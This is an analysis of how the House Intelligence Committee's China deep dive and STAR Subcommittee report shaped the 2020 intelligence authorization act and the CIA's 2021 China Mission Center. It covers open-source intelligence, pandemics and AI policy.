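The committee approved the bill on 31 July 2020, two months before it released the public summary, so it had already voted for an outside review of open-source intelligence when the summary recommended one. The published report came too late to shape the law, though the staff's work may well have done so.

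The House Intelligence Committee's STAR Subcommittee was studying innovation in the agencies at the same time as the deep dive, and its report, *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*, also presents the same study as a result of its own findings.

The study became law on 27 December 2020 as section 623 of the authorization act, which the U.S. House of Representatives and the Senate passed as part of a huge spending package. The House's wording on who should govern open-source work went into the act unchanged. Congress told ODNI to seek a federally funded research centre or a non-governmental body to answer several questions:

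- Which official should be in charge, and with what powers?
- Should the government create a new open-source agency, or put the existing agencies' staff together in one centre?
- Should it revive a career service for open-source specialists?
- What software do the agencies need to collect and sort so much material, and how should they protect Americans' privacy?

ODNI had 270 days, until 23 September 2021, to give the study to Congress "without change", so the agencies could not soften the criticism. The study had to be unclassified, but Congress did not require ODNI to publish it. The act is evidence that Congress ordered the study, but not that ODNI delivered it or that anyone followed its advice.

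Two other sections of the act dealt with the Open Source Enterprise, the CIA office that succeeded the Open Source Center. Section 624, which began in the House bill, ordered the CIA to survey the office's users on how accessible and useful its products were. Section 326 required a plan to make the office easier to use, a strategy for all the agencies, and an analysis of the risks and benefits of an independent open-source centre. Section 326 was not in the House bill, so it probably came from the Senate. If so, Congress would likely have acted on open sources in 2021 even without the deep dive.

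Early results looked poor from outside the government. In October 2021 the Federation of American Scientists (2021), a non-profit research group, saw "no externally visible sign" of improvement. The Open Source Enterprise had shut down its website in 2019 and made its products very hard to get. Earlier in 2021, the CIA had refused to release one of the office's publications, on North Korean missile tests, without disputing that it was unclassified. Officials with government computers may have noticed improvements that the public could not see, but universities and companies, which know a lot about Chinese technology, were still shut out.

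### What survived from the House bill

Other parts of the House bill are close to the deep dive's recommendations. The table compares these parts with the enacted text.

| Subject | House bill | Enacted act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside study of open-source intelligence | 909 | 623 |
| Survey of the Open Source Enterprise's users | 910 | 624 |
| Published research on China from satellite images and maps, with an outside institution | 812 | 612 |
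| Intelligence estimate on pandemics | 906 | 621 |
| Research on new chips for AI | 609 | 502 |
| Shared AI research across the agencies | 608 | Absent |
| Stronger role for ODNI's Director of Science and Technology | 601 | Absent |
| Annual reports on scientific research | 602 | Absent |
| Report on open-source intelligence about foreign science | 908 | Absent |

Congress did more about disease, one of the deep dive's concerns, than about climate change. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to produce the pandemic estimate and told the director to publish an unclassified version. The estimate had to cover the prospects for a worldwide disease surveillance system, including signs that would show whether such a system was working. Congress also required the agencies to give briefings on emerging diseases every year instead of every five years. On climate change, the House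 had wanted to make the Climate Security Advisory Council permanent, but the House and Senate intelligence committees' joint explanation of the act mentions only a study of whether the council was a good model for others.

The technology proposals fared worst. The final act omitted Section 608, the part of the bill closest to the deep dive's recommendation on AI, even though Republicans had not publicly objected to it. Resistance from the Senate or the agencies may explain the omission. The act's classified annex might still contain something similar.

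The loss of section 908 also matters for US intelligence on Chinese AI. The section would have required ODNI to publish an assessment of how the agencies collect and analyse foreign science from open sources, how China does the same, and why the US government had earlier cut money or staff for this work. Congress did order a study, but it covers open sources in general, so an outside expert could answer all its questions without finding out whether the agencies had kept up with the work of Chinese laboratories.

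One section of the act, Section 604, is directly relevant to competition with China in AI. It required ODNI to assess export controls on AI, microchips and the equipment for making them, and to look for ways to cooperate with other countries. This section was not in the House bill either, so it probably did not come from the deep dive.

Neither text includes two of the deep dive's more ambitious proposals, a bipartisan study group on intelligence law and a zero-based review of all intelligence programmes. Members of Congress could form a study group without a law, and the classified annex could require a budget review. But the committee had used its strongest language for the zero-based review, and ordering it in the public text would have been the obvious way to insist on it.

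### Orders to the Pentagon and ODNI

The House Intelligence Committee also gave instructions in its report on the bill. In December 2020, the joint explanation said the executive branch "shall comply with" all of them. The instructions then had the support of both chambers' intelligence committees, but they still did not have the status of law.

The House Intelligence Committee's order on defence analysts was the one closest to the deep dive. The committee wrote that many parts of defence intelligence "remain optimized for counterterrorism" and had not sufficiently adapted, almost the same words as the deep dive's central finding. It told the Pentagon's intelligence chief to work out how much of analysts' time went to each mission at the Defense Intelligence Agency's headquarters and at the military's combatant commands. The Pentagon had to brief the committee by 1 November 2021 on how to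 match staffing to its needs, especially on China and Russia.

The public summary does not include this kind of number. The order does not mention the deep dive, but its wording and subject make a connection likely. The demand was also modest, because the Pentagon was already moving away from counterterrorism, as the committee acknowledged, and the briefing would be for the committee rather than the public.

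The committee gave ODNI until 1 June 2021 to report on emerging technology. ODNI had to propose plans for working better with companies and universities, for a three-year staff exchange with the private sector, and for letting recruits start work before their security clearances came through. It also had to assess whether to create a technology fellowship and an outside advisory board. The committee did not require ODNI to put any of these ideas into effect.

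All nine items in that order have counterparts in the STAR Subcommittee's report. The order does not cite the China review, so the subcommittee's report is the more likely source.

### The STAR Subcommittee's report

The subcommittee published its STAR report on 6 October 2020, less than a week after the deep dive. Himes and his colleagues had spent 18 months studying why agencies with plenty of money and talented people were slow to adopt new technology. The deep dive recommends that the agencies share AI tools and hire more technologists. Its public summary says little about what stops them, but the STAR report explains much of it.

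The subcommittee supported an increase in federal research funding, which had fallen from 1.9 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.7 percent in 2016. China accounted for 26 percent of the world's spending on research and development, and the United States for 28 percent. The subcommittee also wanted a single budget category for software. Congress pays separately for developing, buying and maintaining technology, but a good software team does all three at once and may update its product several times a day.

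The Deep Dive report also blamed Congress for punishing failed experiments and for knowing too little about technology. It suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science until Congress closed it in 1995. This criticism was unusually frank for a congressional report, but most of the members who would have to give up some control over spending sat on other committees.

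The staffing recommendations addressed the agencies' weak position in the job market. The agencies cannot match the salaries of AI companies, and for years applicants also faced long waits for security clearances, though the average time for a Top Secret clearance had recently fallen from 411 days to 79. The subcommittee wanted short fellowships for science graduates, help with student loans, and unclassified work for recruits still waiting for a clearance. One of its examples was open-source intelligence, since a new employee can read Chinese research papers without a clearance.

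Immigration policy was harder to change. More than half of the people with doctorates in American engineering and computing jobs were born abroad, but the intelligence agencies hire only citizens. The subcommittee called for immigration reform, which was far outside its jurisdiction.

On AI standards, the subcommittee argued that the United States should help write international rules for dangerous technologies and should talk to China and Russia about them. It reasoned that "technological races rarely stay won" because knowledge spreads and software is easy to copy or steal. As a starting point, it cited the AI ethics principles that ODNI and the Pentagon had already adopted. It did not propose a particular treaty or a way to verify a rival's compliance, and verifying compliance would be the difficult part of any agreement on AI.

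The subcommittee called the usual framing of innovation as a race with China "overly narrow", but it still made a proposal that would have helped the agencies follow Chinese AI. ODNI's Director of Science and Technology would have advised analysts on rivals' scientific achievements, and Congress would have received a yearly assessment of rivals' research. Without someone in that role, an agency can have good technologists and good China analysts who never work on the same question. The proposal depended on sections 601 and 602 of the House bill, and Congress enacted neither.

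The STAR report ends with a Republican dissent, which makes the lack of one in the deep dive's public summary more significant. The committee's Republicans said Democrats had excluded them from planning the study and often invited them to events at short notice. According to the dissent, Stewart, the subcommittee's senior Republican, did not know the report existed until someone handed it to him after a committee meeting. Republicans also complained that the report did not discuss China's theft of intellectual property. This was a fair criticism, since the report was about keeping a technological lead, though the subcommittee did cover Chinese investment in American start-ups.

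### Did the report lead to the CIA's China Mission Center?

On 7 October 2021 the CIA's director, William Burns, announced the China Mission Center. Mission centres bring together the agency's spies, analysts and technical staff to work on one subject. The CIA (2021) said China needed its own centre because the challenge it posed cut across all the agency's work. Burns also created a Transnational and Technology Mission Center for new technologies, economic security, climate change and global health, and the post of chief technology officer.

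The changes closely match the deep dive. Its central finding lists global health, economic security and climate change as the non-military dangers the agencies had neglected, and the second new centre covers all three. The CIA also promised faster hiring and a one- to two-year fellowship for technology experts, much as the STAR Subcommittee had recommended.

Schiff said he had long urged a shift of this kind. The CIA said the changes came from strategic reviews that Burns had launched that spring, and its announcement did not mention the House committee. Both statements can be true. As committee chairman, Schiff had an interest in showing that oversight works, and the CIA had an interest in presenting the reorganisation as its director's idea rather than as a response to criticism.

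The CIA's account is better supported, since it names a specific process that led directly to the decision. The evidence that the deep dive influenced the decision is circumstantial. CIA officials very probably read the committee's criticism, because each agency the staff examined could comment on the chapter about itself. But Burns worked for a new president, Joe Biden, who had his own reasons to care about China, climate change and pandemics, and Burns might well have created the same two centres without the committee's report. The classified chapter on the CIA could help settle the matter if it recommended a China centre.

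China-related spending reportedly rose by 20 percent in the 2021 intelligence budget, but the published report can't have been the original cause. That financial year began on 1 October 2020, the day after the committee released its summary, so officials must have planned much of the increase earlier. Committee staff had been questioning the agencies about China since 2019 and may have encouraged the increase. The amounts for each agency are in the classified schedule, so outsiders can't check the figure or find out how the agencies spent the money.

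### Later attention to AI

The idea of sharing AI across the agencies predated the deep dive and continued after it. ODNI published a strategy for using AI in January 2019, four months before the review started. The Senate's authorization bill for 2022, as published by the U.S. Congress, includes a section called "Plan for artificial intelligence digital ecosystem". The title suggests a common set of tools and data, which is roughly what the House committee had wanted. But the title is very weak evidence that the House report influenced the bill, especially since ODNI had been working on the subject for years.

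Congress has also examined Chinese AI more directly. In April 2025 the House select committee on China published a report on DeepSeek, the company whose V4 Pro model CAISI later tested. An investigation of one company can examine its products and conduct in detail, and readers can check much of that against public evidence. Most of the deep dive's evidence had to stay secret because the report examined whether American intelligence agencies understood China. Even a good report on DeepSeek would not show whether those agencies had anticipated the company's rise.
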